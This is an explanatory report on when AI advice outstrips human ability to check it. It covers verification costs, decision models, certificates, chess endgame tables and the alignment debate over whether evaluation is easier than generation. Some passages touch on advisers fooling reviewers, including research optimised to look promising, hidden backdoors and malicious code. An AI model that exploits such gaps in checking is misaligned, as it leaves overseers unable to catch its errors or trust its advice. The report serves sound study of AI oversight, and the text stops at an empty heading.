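# When AI advice becomes too advanced for humans to check

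## What it means to check advice, and when checking fails

Much of the work people give to artificial intelligence is advice. A person asks an AI system a question, the system gives an answer or a recommendation, and the person decides what to do. The system does not carry out the decision itself. Writers on AI safety have long discussed systems restricted in this way, often calling them "oracle AI" or "tool AI". The appeal is that if the advice is bad, somebody can notice and decline to follow it. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on generative AI in university mathematics, describes this division of labour as AI generating and the human verifying, and calls it the optimistic approach.

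Written out, the claim that this arrangement is safe looks something like this:

1. The AI system only advises, and a person decides whether to act.
2. The person checks the advice before acting on it.
3. The check catches wrong advice often enough for what is at stake.
4. Therefore, wrong advice seldom leads to serious harm.

An institution can keep premises 1 and 2 true by rule, because they describe how it organises its work. It cannot do the same for premise 3, which depends on how hard the advice is to judge and how able the people judging it are. A company may keep the same form, reviewer and signature while the advice advances from something the reviewer could have worked out in an afternoon to something nobody on the staff could have produced. If there is a level of AI capability above which premise 3 fails, the argument does not support its conclusion above that level, even though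 the arrangement looks the same. People who acted on the advice would then be relying on trust, which here means acting because of what they believe about the adviser, without having checked the advice itself. Researchers dispute whether an adviser that never acts needs to be aligned, that is, built so that its aims agree with those of its users, and much of that dispute depends on premise 3.

### Outcome, argument and adviser

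Checking advice here means getting evidence, beyond the adviser's word, that the advice is right. For example, a water company might ask an AI system how to stop lead from its old pipes getting into the drinking water. The system recommends a different corrosion inhibitor, a chemical that coats the inside of the pipes. The company could check the outcome by dosing a few streets with the new inhibitor and measuring the lead at the taps. It could check the argument by having a chemist read the reasoning, look up the data behind it and redo the calculations. Or it could check the adviser by finding out how well the system's recommendations had worked at forty other water companies.

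Only the street trial and the chemist's reading check the advice, because a check must give a different result, at least some of the time, when the advice is wrong. The record from the forty other companies is often good evidence, but it applies equally to all of the system's recommendations. If 95% of them turned out well, the company may be 95% confident in this one, but it would be just as confident if this one were among the bad 5%. Looking into the adviser shows how much trust is reasonable, but a person who acts on the advice still has to trust the adviser.

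Checking advice by its outcome works only if the outcome appears before the decision is due, in a trial small enough that a failure would be survivable. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) call the wait for an outcome "feedback latency", and their examples range from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture capital investment. Lead levels in the water company's trial may take months to settle. If a decision comes only once, there may be no way to test the advice on a small scale first, as the water company can on a side street.

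An argument check avoids the wait, but a reader can see the whole argument and still miss a flaw. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of an AI agent that operates a computer for a person, and finds that participants missed small but consequential errors when the display listed the agent's steps with summaries in between. Readers also rely on features that often accompany good arguments but aren't part of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects studies in which users took a fluent style or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its stated plan. Someone who accepts an argument because it reads well is in effect using weak evidence to judge the adviser.

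### What "infeasible" can mean

People say that they "could not verify" a recommendation in at least three quite different situations, and the remedies differ too.

Sometimes a check is impossible in principle. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every computer program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. So no amount of time or talent will produce a general check on advice of the form "this program will finish". But such impossibility results usually apply to a whole class of questions, and many individual questions in the class can still be checked. For most ten-line programs, a person can tell by reading the code whether the program will stop.

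More often a check exists, but nobody has the time or skill to carry it out. The chemist could verify a calculation of two million steps if she lived long enough. She could also judge an argument from a branch of chemistry that nobody has learned yet, if she could learn it first.

And sometimes a competent person could do the check by Friday, but it is not worth the cost. Catalini and colleagues give this condition a formula. In their model the cost of verifying a task is

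cost = w(S) × t / S

where t is the feedback latency, S is the verifier's stock of experience and w(S) is the wage that such experience commands. Experience comes in twice. It lowers the cost, because a seasoned judge can foresee how a thing will turn out without waiting for it, and it raises the cost through the wage. If the wage climbs faster than experience saves time, the better checker is also the less affordable one. A task becomes "economically unverifiable" in the model when the cost exceeds the budget for verifying it, and Catalini and colleagues keep this apart from verification that is structurally impossible. The formula is an assumption and they do not estimate it from data. It also counts waiting as a cost even when the reviewer is doing nothing meanwhile, on the reasoning that somebody remains liable for an undetected error the whole time.

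A larger budget fixes the third condition, but it can't supply skill that no one on the market has. It may only pay for more people to sign off on advice they can't check. In this report, "verification threshold" means the level of AI capability above which a given person or institution, in a given domain, can't tell right advice from wrong using any check that their time, skill and budget allow. Checking may still be possible in principle, so the claim that such a threshold exists is weaker than it may sound, and also harder to refute. For example, if a water company has to make a decision by March and can't find a chemist able to check the advice in time, the claim holds even if some conceivable chemist could have settled the question.

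### A limit relative to the checker

The definition leaves open who checks, with what aids, in which domain, and with how much tolerance for error. A national laboratory may be able to check a recommendation that a small utility has to take on faith. Aids can matter as much as training. In the extreme case, a person can accept a theorem whose proof he could never have followed, because a small computer program has confirmed every step of a formal proof. *Ascertaining Learning* separates domains where checks are bounded, and take less work than producing the answer, from those where checks are unbounded, and demand full competence in the work. It counts ill-structured modelling, unfamiliar problems and research-level argument, where AI is most useful, as unbounded. Tolerance for error depends on what a mistake would do. A reviewer who misses one bad recommendation in ten may be adequate for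 choosing office software but useless for a reactor.

The claim that "AI has passed the point where humans can check it" is therefore neither true nor false until someone specifies the system, the date and the reader. Even on the same day, one reader may be able to check a system's advice when another can't.

Two attempts to name the limit appeared in 2026. One is the "discernment horizon", which Steve Yegge, a software engineer and essayist, proposed in an essay called "The Flat Curve Society". *Relative Superintelligence* (Pesce, 2026) retells the idea. The horizon is set by "the hardest answer you can judge". Past it, a user cannot tell whether the model is right and would not notice any difference if the model were better. Yegge contrasts this with a harmless limit, the "demand horizon", at which a person's hardest problem is too easy to show a difference between two AI models. Anyone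 who brings a harder problem moves that limit outwards. Companies have both horizons too. Some have no problems left that are hard enough to show that a stronger model is stronger, while others receive work that nobody in the firm can grade. Pesce concludes that the most commercially valuable system is the most capable one whose output the buyer can still verify.

This idea has the merit of making the limit depend on who is judging. Yegge's slogan, which Pesce quotes as "Superhuman means unverifiable," loses that merit by equating being unable to produce an answer with being unable to judge it. Pesce's own example of a superhuman ability is evidence against the slogan. He cites a model that discovers software vulnerabilities that had survived decades of human review, yet anyone with a copy of the software and a working exploit can run the exploit and see whether it breaks in. The slogan can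 therefore hold at most for answers that lack such a test, and how many do is an open question at this point. Pesce, who says that the AI system Claude drafted his essay from his notes, reports no measurement of where anybody's horizon lies.

The second attempt starts with what the human must retain. *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold" for a particular domain, role and deployment. This is the least understanding a person needs to validate outputs beyond their surface plausibility, reconstruct the reasoning under time pressure, and recognise when a task has left its safe limits and needs escalating. Strength in one of these abilities cannot make up for the lack of another. Lin, Ge and colleagues use the term "empty oversight" for what happens below the threshold, where a person keeps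 approving outputs but has no basis for rejecting them. They suggest that people get there because receiving finished answers stops them constructing answers themselves, so their grasp of the task decays. Because the answers are mostly right, nobody notices until something abnormal happens.

Lin and colleagues would find out which side of the threshold a reviewer is on by testing the reviewer without the AI. A programmer might have to diagnose a bug that the examiners had planted. A doctor might review patient charts with errors inserted, or list the possible diagnoses unaided. If the reviewers fail, the institution should redesign the interaction, narrow the human role or move the responsibility to someone who can carry it. Planted errors directly measure the most important property of a check, its detection rate, which is the probability that it rejects wrong advice. But examiners can plant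 only the errors they can think of, and a very capable AI may make other kinds of mistakes.

Lin and colleagues offer a position paper without experiments, so their claim that oversight tends to collapse at a threshold rather than fade gradually remains a conjecture. Their threshold concerns the decline of human skill, while Yegge's concerns the improvement of machines. Either change widens the capability gap, the difference in ability between the adviser and the checker, so a reviewer who kept every skill could still fall behind. The demand for reconstruction also seems to ask for more than checking requires. Someone can fully check a factorisation into two primes by multiplying them together, without knowing how anybody found them. But Lin and colleagues are concerned with accountability as well as correctness, and that may justify the stricter standard for a person who has to answer for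 the result.

### Accepting, checking or refusing: an illustration

A person who receives advice can accept it unchecked, check it first, or refuse it. Pauker and Kassirer formalised nearly the same choice for medicine in 1980. As *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* summarises it, a doctor who suspects a disease does nothing if its probability is low, orders a test if it is middling, and treats without testing if it is high. The illustration below replaces the probability of disease with the probability that advice is wrong, and uses invented numbers in arbitrary units of value.

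Let q be the chance that the advice is wrong, d the detection rate, and f the false-alarm rate, which is the probability that the check rejects advice that is in fact right. Let G be the gain from following good advice, L the loss from following bad advice, and c the cost of checking. Then the options are worth, on average:

- accepting unchecked: (1 − q)G − qL
- checking, and following only what passes: (1 − q)(1 − f)G − q(1 − d)L − c
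- refusing: 0

In the expression for checking, right advice passes the check with probability 1 − f and gains the person G, while wrong advice passes with probability 1 − d and loses them L. The expression also subtracts c for the check itself, whether the advice is right or wrong.

| Situation | q | d | f | G | L | c | Accept | Check | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able checker, fallible adviser | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 50 | 100 | 5 | 20 | 29 | 0 |
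| Outmatched checker, reliable adviser | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 50 | 100 | 20 | 47 | 17.8 | 0 |
| Outmatched checker, catastrophic loss | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 50 | 100,000 | 20 | −1,951 | −1,380.8 | 0 |

The able checker should check, because checking gives a net gain of 29, compared with 20 for accepting everything. Accepting everything gains 40 from the good advice and loses 20 to the bad. With checking, the good advice brings in 38 and the bad loses 4, and we subtract 5 for the checking itself.

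The outmatched checker, whose adviser errs once in fifty times, should accept the advice without checking, which is worth 47. Checking earns 39.2 and loses 1.4, and the check itself subtracts another 20, leaving 17.8. Even without that deduction, checking would be worth only 37.8, because the checker rejects a fifth of the good advice and catches less than a third of the rare bad advice.

When the loss rises to 100,000, accepting the advice and checking it both lead to large losses on average, so refusing it is best. Refusing is also best for the able checker, who would average −19,960 by accepting and −3,967 by checking. With that checker's other numbers held fixed, checking would be worthwhile only if the detection rate exceeded 99.8%. The tolerable error rate therefore depends on the size of the possible loss, and a check that works well for ordinary losses can be worthless for very large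 ones.

Subtracting one expression from another gives the condition under which checking beats accepting:

qdL > (1 − q)fG + c

The left side is the loss that the check averts, and the right side is the good advice it wastes and the resources it uses. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* derives the doctor's thresholds by the same method, setting the expected value of testing equal to that of each alternative. For the able checker, with everything but q held fixed, checking is the best choice when q is between about 9% and 63%. If the advice is wrong less often than that, it is better to accept it all, and if it is wrong more often, to refuse it all. For the outmatched checker at ordinary stakes, no such range exists, because checking beats accepting only when q is above 75% and beats refusing only when q is below about 18%.

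There is a general form of this result. A check has most to offer where accepting and refusing come out equal, which happens at q = G/(G + L), or one third with a gain of 50 and a loss of 100. Working out the value of checking at that point shows that a check can be the best option for some value of q only if

c < (d − f) × GL/(G + L)

The right-hand side is 25 for the able checker, who pays 5, and about 3.3 for the outmatched checker, who pays 20. The quality of the check affects this value only through d − f, which is how much more often the check rejects wrong advice than right advice. If that difference falls to zero, the check is not worth paying for at any price.

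Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in the light of evidence, shows the same thing from the side of belief. The probability that advice is right once it has passed the check is

(1 − q)(1 − f) / [(1 − q)(1 − f) + q(1 − d)]

For the able checker this is 0.76/0.80, so passing the check raises confidence from 80% to 95%. For the outmatched checker it is 0.784/0.798, so confidence rises only from 98% to about 98.2%. Passing multiplies the odds that the advice is right by (1 − f)/(1 − d), which is 4.75 for the able checker and about 1.14 for the outmatched one. When d equals f, the factor is exactly 1 and the check provides no information, however long or carefully the person worked on it.

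Advice that fails the outmatched checker's test is still right 97% of the time, and following it would still be worth about 45 on average, so a sensible person would follow it despite the failed check. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* states the medical rule that a test is useful only if the result is likely to influence what the doctor does. By that standard, the outmatched checker has no useful test.

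Real values of d and f are scarce, but one study comes close to supplying them. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave 1,372 people puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have intuitive but wrong answers. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the experimenters had secretly set to give either the correct answer or a wrong one. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in an experiment with 359 of them, participants followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. If rejecting advice counts as judging it wrong, the detection rate is about 20% and the false-alarm rate about 7%. At those rates, if half of the advice is right, only about 54% of the advice that participants follow is right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study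 finds* reports that people scored about 46% without assistance, 71% when the chatbot was right and roughly 31% when it was wrong. They also grew more confident in their answers, including the wrong ones.

The puzzles are short, and a patient adult can check the answers with a pencil, so this result is not evidence that the participants had reached a verification threshold. Wharton's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that participants who had incentives for accuracy and immediate feedback were far more likely to override wrong advice. The 20% therefore reflects what people did, and they could have done better. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, cites work by Schemmer and colleagues that treats the ability to tell good advice from bad as separate from the habit of acting on the difference. A verification threshold concerns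 the ability, while pay and training may improve the habit.

This repair costs more as advisers improve, however. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that when errors are rare, the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply, because reviewers must work at examining outputs that are nearly always correct. In the model's terms, a fall in q raises c. It may also lower d. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when an AI prediction comes with high confidence. The policy that performed best in that paper's analysis automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave the uncertain ones to humans. An institution can therefore move partway from the able checker's row of the table to the outmatched checker's without any reviewer becoming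 less skilled, and each step can be a reasonable saving.

The outmatched checker who accepts everything may even be better off, earning 47 while the able checker earns 29. The model doesn't imply that losing the ability to check is harmful in itself. But the 47 assumes that q is 2%, and a person who cannot check the advice has to take that figure from the adviser's record. Suppose that on some new kind of question the true figure is 40%. Accepting is then worth −10. An able checker would soon suspect something, because the share of advice failing the check would rise from 6.5% to 35%. For the outmatched checker it would rise only from about 20% to 24%, and the closer d is to f, the smaller the change. The outmatched checker can no longer tell whether a particular piece of advice is wrong, and would also be slow to notice that the advice in general had got worse.

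## Which advice is easier to check than to produce

The outmatched checker was in trouble because its detection rate was low. For some kinds of advice, though, the detection rate doesn't fall as the adviser becomes more capable.

### Certificates

*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) uses the standard example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers. Recovering the primes from their product is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on that. But if an adviser of any kind claims that two numbers are the factors, a computer can multiply them in a split second and compare the result with the original product.

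The two numbers are a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets someone confirm an answer without redoing the work of finding it. A completed Sudoku is another. However long the solver took, the checker only has to confirm that the printed clues are unchanged and that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9.

In the earlier model's terms, checking a certificate has a detection rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0, and it takes very little effort. These rates don't depend on who produced the answer. Even an adviser built to deceive could not pass off the wrong factors, because they would not multiply to the right number. This is why a weaker party can sometimes check a stronger one, however large the gap in capability.

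Computer scientists call the class of problems with this property NP. Roughly, a type of yes-or-no question, such as "can this grid be completed?", belongs to NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in reasonable time. "Reasonable" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, so doubling the length might multiply the time by four or eight. The class P, which lies within NP, contains the questions that a computer can answer from scratch within the same sort of limit. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains questions outside P, which would mean that some answers are easy to check and hard to find, but nobody has proved it.

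The definition requires a certificate only when the answer is "yes". Suppose a headteacher asks an AI system for a timetable in which no teacher has to be in two rooms at once. If the system finds one, a clerk can check it in an afternoon. If it reports that no such timetable exists, there may be no short proof to check, because the claim is about every possible timetable. The same problem arises when advice claims that something is "best". A delivery company can confirm that a route is 400 kilometres long by adding up the distances, but to confirm that it is the shortest, the company would have to rule out every other route.

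### A tree of replies

The claim that a chess move wins is even harder to certify. It means that the player has an answer to every reply the opponent can make, all the way to checkmate. A single line of play can't establish this, because the opponent could have chosen differently at any turn. The proof has to be a tree that branches each time the opponent moves. If the opponent replies twenty times and has three moves to choose from each time, the tree has 3^20 lines, or about 3.5 billion.

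Claims of this form belong to a larger class called PSPACE, the questions a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. A program can work through a tree of replies one line at a time and keep only the current line in memory, so it needs little memory but may take an enormous amount of time.

Ordinary chess has a fixed board, so theorists study how its difficulty grows by using boards of n by n squares. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed in 1981 that computing perfect play on these boards takes time exponential in n if no rule cuts long games short. In 1983, James Storer proved that deciding who wins the generalised game is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. Unless NP and PSPACE are the same class, which few expect, short written certificates cannot cover every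 true claim that a move wins. A checker who can question the adviser, as in interactive proofs and debate, can gather more evidence than a certificate provides.

### Chess endings that nobody can explain

For chess positions with few pieces, programmers have computed endgame tables in advance. Each table lists every position with a given set of pieces and its result under perfect play. A program builds the table backwards from the checkmates. It marks the positions from which a player can deliver checkmate, then the positions where every legal move leads to one of those. It repeats this process until it finds no new positions to mark, and the remaining positions are draws.

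The seven-piece tables cover about 424 trillion positions. According to Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, generating one version took exactly five months on two machines, one of which had 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory. The longest forced mates grow quickly with the number of pieces. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) lists more than 30 moves with four pieces, 115 with five, 262 with six and 549 with seven. In the 549-move mate, White promotes a pawn to a knight after six moves. This leaves queen and knight against rook, bishop and knight, an ending that can take 517 moves before anyone captures a piece. The longest mate that Marc Bourzutschky found in the eight-piece endings without pawns takes 584 moves, although people had speculated that eight pieces might lead to mates of more than 1,000.

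*Can we solve chess one day* (2010) recounts how these tables overturned centuries of belief that certain endings were drawn. Winning those endings takes over a hundred perfect moves. In ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales*, a man bets a dollar on a database ending, fetches the grandmaster Artur Yusupov to play it for him, and still loses. The storyteller calls the play of such programs "completely incomprehensible".

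But a computer can check the tables in very simple steps. Let k count single moves by either player. The entry "wins in k" is sound if some legal move leads to a position marked "loses in k − 1" for the other player. The entry "loses in k" is sound if the player has at least one legal move and every legal move leads to a position marked as a win for the other player in k − 1 or fewer. "Loses in 0" means checkmate. If every entry passes, all the claimed wins are real, because each entry depends only on entries with smaller numbers, down to checkmate.

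A club player with a board could check any one entry in the table in about a minute. At that rate, checking all 424 trillion would take about 800 million years. Checking a random sample would not be enough if somebody had tampered with the table, since a false claim can depend on a single bad entry, which the sample would almost certainly miss. A person who follows the table can therefore check its advice only by using a program, and may understand none of it. It is possible to check the advice without understanding it because the rules of chess define exactly what counts as a win.

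An engine without a large enough table can recommend the winning move without showing that it wins. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* describes a position from the 1998 World Under-18 Championship in which Black had a forced mate in 370 moves and only one move that kept it. A strong engine with six-piece tables, given a minute on a modern laptop, chose that move but evaluated Black as only slightly better.

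### Whether checking is usually easier

Most advice is about subjects that lack rules as exact as those of chess. Researchers disagree about whether checking such advice is still easier than producing it. The question matters to them because many hope to delegate alignment research to AI systems and have humans check the results.

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI at the time, calls it a very general principle that evaluation is easier than generation in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He observes that football spectators can tell which side is ahead in a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Companies judge their employees' work in far less time than the work takes, and if they couldn't, promotions and firings would be more or less random. His most quantitative example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning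 conference. Writing a paper for it takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about twelve, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

The 77% agreement is less impressive than it looks because the conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a random quarter would agree 62.5% of the time. Both committees may also miss the same well-written mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right. Still, 77% is above chance, so committees do learn something about 1,000 hours of work from twelve hours of reading.

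Leike also lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't measure the active ingredient without a laboratory, and sellers offer many poor products. A reviewer can't safely run code that may be malicious, and Leike thinks rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a hidden flaw. For example, someone can plant a backdoor in an AI model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know about this trick would not look for it.

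Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, starts with everyday examples of delegation. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He also thinks a checker can send back an answer that is too obscure to judge and ask for a clearer one.

John Wentworth, who also works on alignment, argues that NP doesn't support this view in the way it seems to. NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the ease of checking within NP is little evidence that checking is easier in general. Outside NP, checking can be harder than producing. For example, anyone can write a program that halts, but Turing proved that no general method can determine whether any given program halts. Christiano's reply is again to send back any program if it isn't obvious whether it halts.

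In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024), Wentworth predicts that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, he would usually find faults that he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little incentive to fix such faults because buyers don't notice them. His best-known example, from *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, is a portable air conditioner with an average rating of 4.7 stars out of 5 and only one hose. It blows air from the room out of the window, which draws warm air in from outside. Critics of the example put the loss of efficiency at about 25–30% and suspect that the official energy ratings already include it. The fault may therefore be milder than Wentworth supposes, but the star rating doesn't show it, and a buyer could check every feature they thought of without considering the hose.

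Some of Wentworth's other cases have no test at all. For example, he can't write down a condition that would identify the best refrigerator for him by his own long-term values. A mathematical proof wouldn't help, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are correct. He describes such problems as lying outside NP, but they aren't really computational problems, because nobody knows how to write a program that would eventually solve them, as a programmer can for chess on a large board.

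Both camps can find good examples in software. The AI researcher Jason Wei observes in his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that engineers need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Wentworth imagines a contractor sending him a large piece of C code, and he can't tell whether it has security holes. Clicking around a site tests only a few inputs, but code is secure only if it withstands every input an attacker might try. The claim that it is secure therefore resembles the claim that no timetable exists.

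Christiano answers that a security hole is usually easy to confirm once somebody has found it, because the finder can demonstrate the attack. He has looked at entries to a contest for C programs that hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and reports that laypeople can recognise the trick fairly quickly when someone points it out, which an AI critic might do. Wentworth replies that people would mostly fail to notice the tricks that are hard to confirm, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano responds that one can look for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and that he had not seen any that needed much time or expertise. The exchange seems to me to favour Christiano on demonstrable flaws in software, but his argument doesn't help with the refrigerator, where a critic has nothing to demonstrate.

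The dispute is partly about two different claims. Christiano and Leike hold that checking takes less ability or effort than producing, while Wentworth's examples show that checking can be hard. Both can be true of the same refrigerator, which is hard to judge and harder to build. If checking is relatively easy, people can check work somewhat beyond what they could produce, so the verification threshold lies above their own level. But the safety of advice depends on the detection rate, which could be 90% or 30% even if checking is easier than producing. Christiano considers a meaningful chance of catching a cheat enough for delegation, but, as in the earlier model, that depends on how much harm a missed cheat would do.

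The detection rate can also mislead when the adviser searches for answers that reviewers will like. In the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a commenter objects that optimising for research that looks promising to human reviewers also rewards research that fools them. Suppose a system generates 1,000 proposals, only one of which is sound, and reviewers accept the sound one and 5% of the others. Although they catch 95% of the wrong proposals, about 50 of the 51 they accept are wrong. The same search would be harmless for answers with a certificate, such as factorisations, because multiplying the factors would expose every wrong answer, however many the system generated.

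Leike had become more optimistic about alignment by 2026, but mostly for reasons other than progress on checking. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that people can still read and understand what the models produce, and that many current methods will not work the same way once they can't. He reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", although his team at Anthropic focused its oversight research on them for much of 2025. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues) defines fuzzy tasks as those that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Extra reviewers add little if they all share the flaw. Leike's plan avoids part of the problem because it requires only an AI researcher about as good as his own team, working in a field the team knows well.

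### Making advice easier to check

According to Wei, people can change how much easier a task is to check than to solve. Some tasks start out no easier to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. A new diet, such as eating only bison and broccoli, takes a moment to propose and years to test. But an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and thorough test cases let a programmer check code without reading as much of it. Someone has to prepare these aids beforehand, which is difficult when the advice goes beyond what anyone has worked out.

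Wei also proposes what he calls "verifier's law": the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do that task. He gives five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The checker can rank solutions by quality, beyond passing or failing them.

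Finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons meets all five conditions. Google's AlphaEvolve, which Wei describes as a very clever form of guess-and-check, optimises answers to problems like this one. Wei's broader evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all the popular ones meet the first four conditions. He adds that a benchmark that didn't meet those four would struggle to become popular. The benchmark record therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks and offers little evidence of how AI does on them.

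If the law is roughly right, AI systems will tend to overtake people soonest on tasks where answers are easy to check, so people may still be able to check a system's answers even when it is far more capable than they are. But success on these tasks can mislead users about the system's advice on questions where answers are harder to check. For example, thousands of correct factorisations give users little evidence about whether the system's advice on diets is good.

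### A theorem about advisers that never err

People would have less need of certificates if an adviser kept silent whenever it might be wrong. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that such an adviser has a limit of its own. They use three definitions:

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A group of people trusts the system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
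- A system is human-level if, for every problem to which a human has a provably correct solution, it has some chance above zero of solving that problem too.

The theorem is that no system can have all three properties. The main proof concerns an AI system, A, that examines computer programs. It classifies each as "well-behaved", meaning that the program halts on every input, or "not well-behaved", or else answers "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, G, that takes as its input another program P and a record T of a run of A. G first tests whether T is a genuine record of A examining P and concluding that P is well-behaved. If it isn't, G stops. If it is, G runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns an output different from P's. The argument then goes as follows:

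1. If A is accurate, G always halts. G runs P only when A has certified P, and in that case P halts.
2. If A is accurate, it can never certify G. Suppose it did, and let T be the record. Given the pair (G, T), G would run itself on that same pair and have to return an output different from its own, which is impossible.
3. People who trust A assume that it is accurate, so step 1 gives them a short proof that G halts.
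4. Those people can therefore solve a problem that A can't, and A is not human-level.

Engineers could train a new version of A to handle G, but the new version would have a G of its own.

The people outdo A only because they assume in step 3 that A is accurate. A could itself print the statement "if A is accurate, G halts", but the people use their assumption to conclude that G does halt. If the assumption is false, their proof fails. People who don't trust A have no such proof, so the theorem gives no example of a problem on which they beat A.

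The result still holds when the definitions are loosened somewhat. Panigrahy and Sharan consider systems that give probabilities and need only be within 0.25 of the true probability. If such a system always finishes its own computation, there is still a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 and on which the system always abstains. They prove related results for planning and for whether one point in a network can be reached from another.

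The theorem has little direct bearing on ordinary advice. Real advisers make mistakes, so they are not accurate in the sense it requires. A system that fails on a single contrived problem does not count as human-level, though Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that it could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest, more speculatively, that general-purpose systems might meet self-referential problems in practice. But a water company choosing a corrosion inhibitor is not asking about G, and the theorem does not limit how well its chemist can check the answer.

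### Kinds of advice compared

*Can we safely automate alignment research* sorts research by how people evaluate it. On "number-go-up" tasks, they can look at a score. In normal science, they have a good track record of evaluating results. In conceptual research, they mostly have to think the work through, which is a comparatively weak check. The table sorts the examples above in a similar way, based on rough judgements.

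| Advice | Does a certificate exist? | How long is it? | How soon does the outcome show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "These are the factors of this number" | Yes, the factors | About as long as the number | At once |
| "No timetable can satisfy these rules" | Sometimes, as a formal proof | Possibly far longer than the rules | Never directly, though a working timetable would refute it |
| "This move wins" (seven pieces) | Yes, the endgame table | Up to trillions of entries | After as many as 549 moves, and only for one line of play |
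| "This move wins" (full board) | None that anyone can compute in most positions | The tree of replies is too large to write out | At the end of the game, which also depends on later moves |
| "This program passes these tests" | Yes, the test run | Short | Within seconds or minutes |
| "This program has no security holes" | Only relative to a written specification | Often as long as the program, or longer | When someone breaks in, perhaps years later |
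| "This diet will improve people's health" | No | None to measure | After years |
| "This refrigerator best fits your long-term values" | No, because nobody can write the test | None to measure | Perhaps never clearly |
| "This is the right way to think about the problem" | No | Arguments can be any length | Often never |

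## The gap between AI and human models of the world

Some advice is quick to read but hard to check. Suppose an AI system tells a water company to keep a corrosion inhibitor out of its cast-iron pipes because of a reaction that no chemist has described. The company's chemist understands every word and has all the time she needs, but she can't judge the argument because it rests on a fact missing from her world model, the internal picture of how things work that she uses to make predictions. A second chemist wouldn't help, because he would be missing the same fact.

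### Solutions that people would not recognise

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. A strong chess program's moves are uncontainable for a novice, although the novice knows that the program won't physically knock over the pieces. Uncontainability alone does little to stop people from checking an agent's advice, because a novice who can't foresee a checkmate can still confirm it once it happens.

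The strong form of the idea concerns missing facts. Yudkowsky imagines someone in the 11th century who wants a cooler house. They would understand running river water over some surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner. The companion entry *Strong uncontainability* lists some of what they would need to know, such as how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. The buyers in Wentworth's example, by contrast, could have understood the problem with a single hose but didn't think of it.

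Yudkowsky claims only that the householder would fail to recognise the solution before anyone has run the machine or explained it. Once it is running, he can put his hand in front of it and feel whether it works. Someone who lacks the relevant facts therefore cannot check the argument but can still check the outcome, which helps little when a decision comes only once.

*Strong uncontainability* gives arguments on both sides about how common such solutions are. People in the 10th century could not have anticipated the 20th, and there is no obvious reason to think the present generation is the first to know the true laws of the universe. On the other hand, people know some domains very well. However clever an agent is, it should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Human psychology is much less settled, and the entry treats it as a likely source of surprises.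 The historical comparison is also hopeful, because people in the two centuries differed in knowledge rather than in brains. A 10th-century child raised today could learn to repair air conditioners.

### Information that a model uses but does not report

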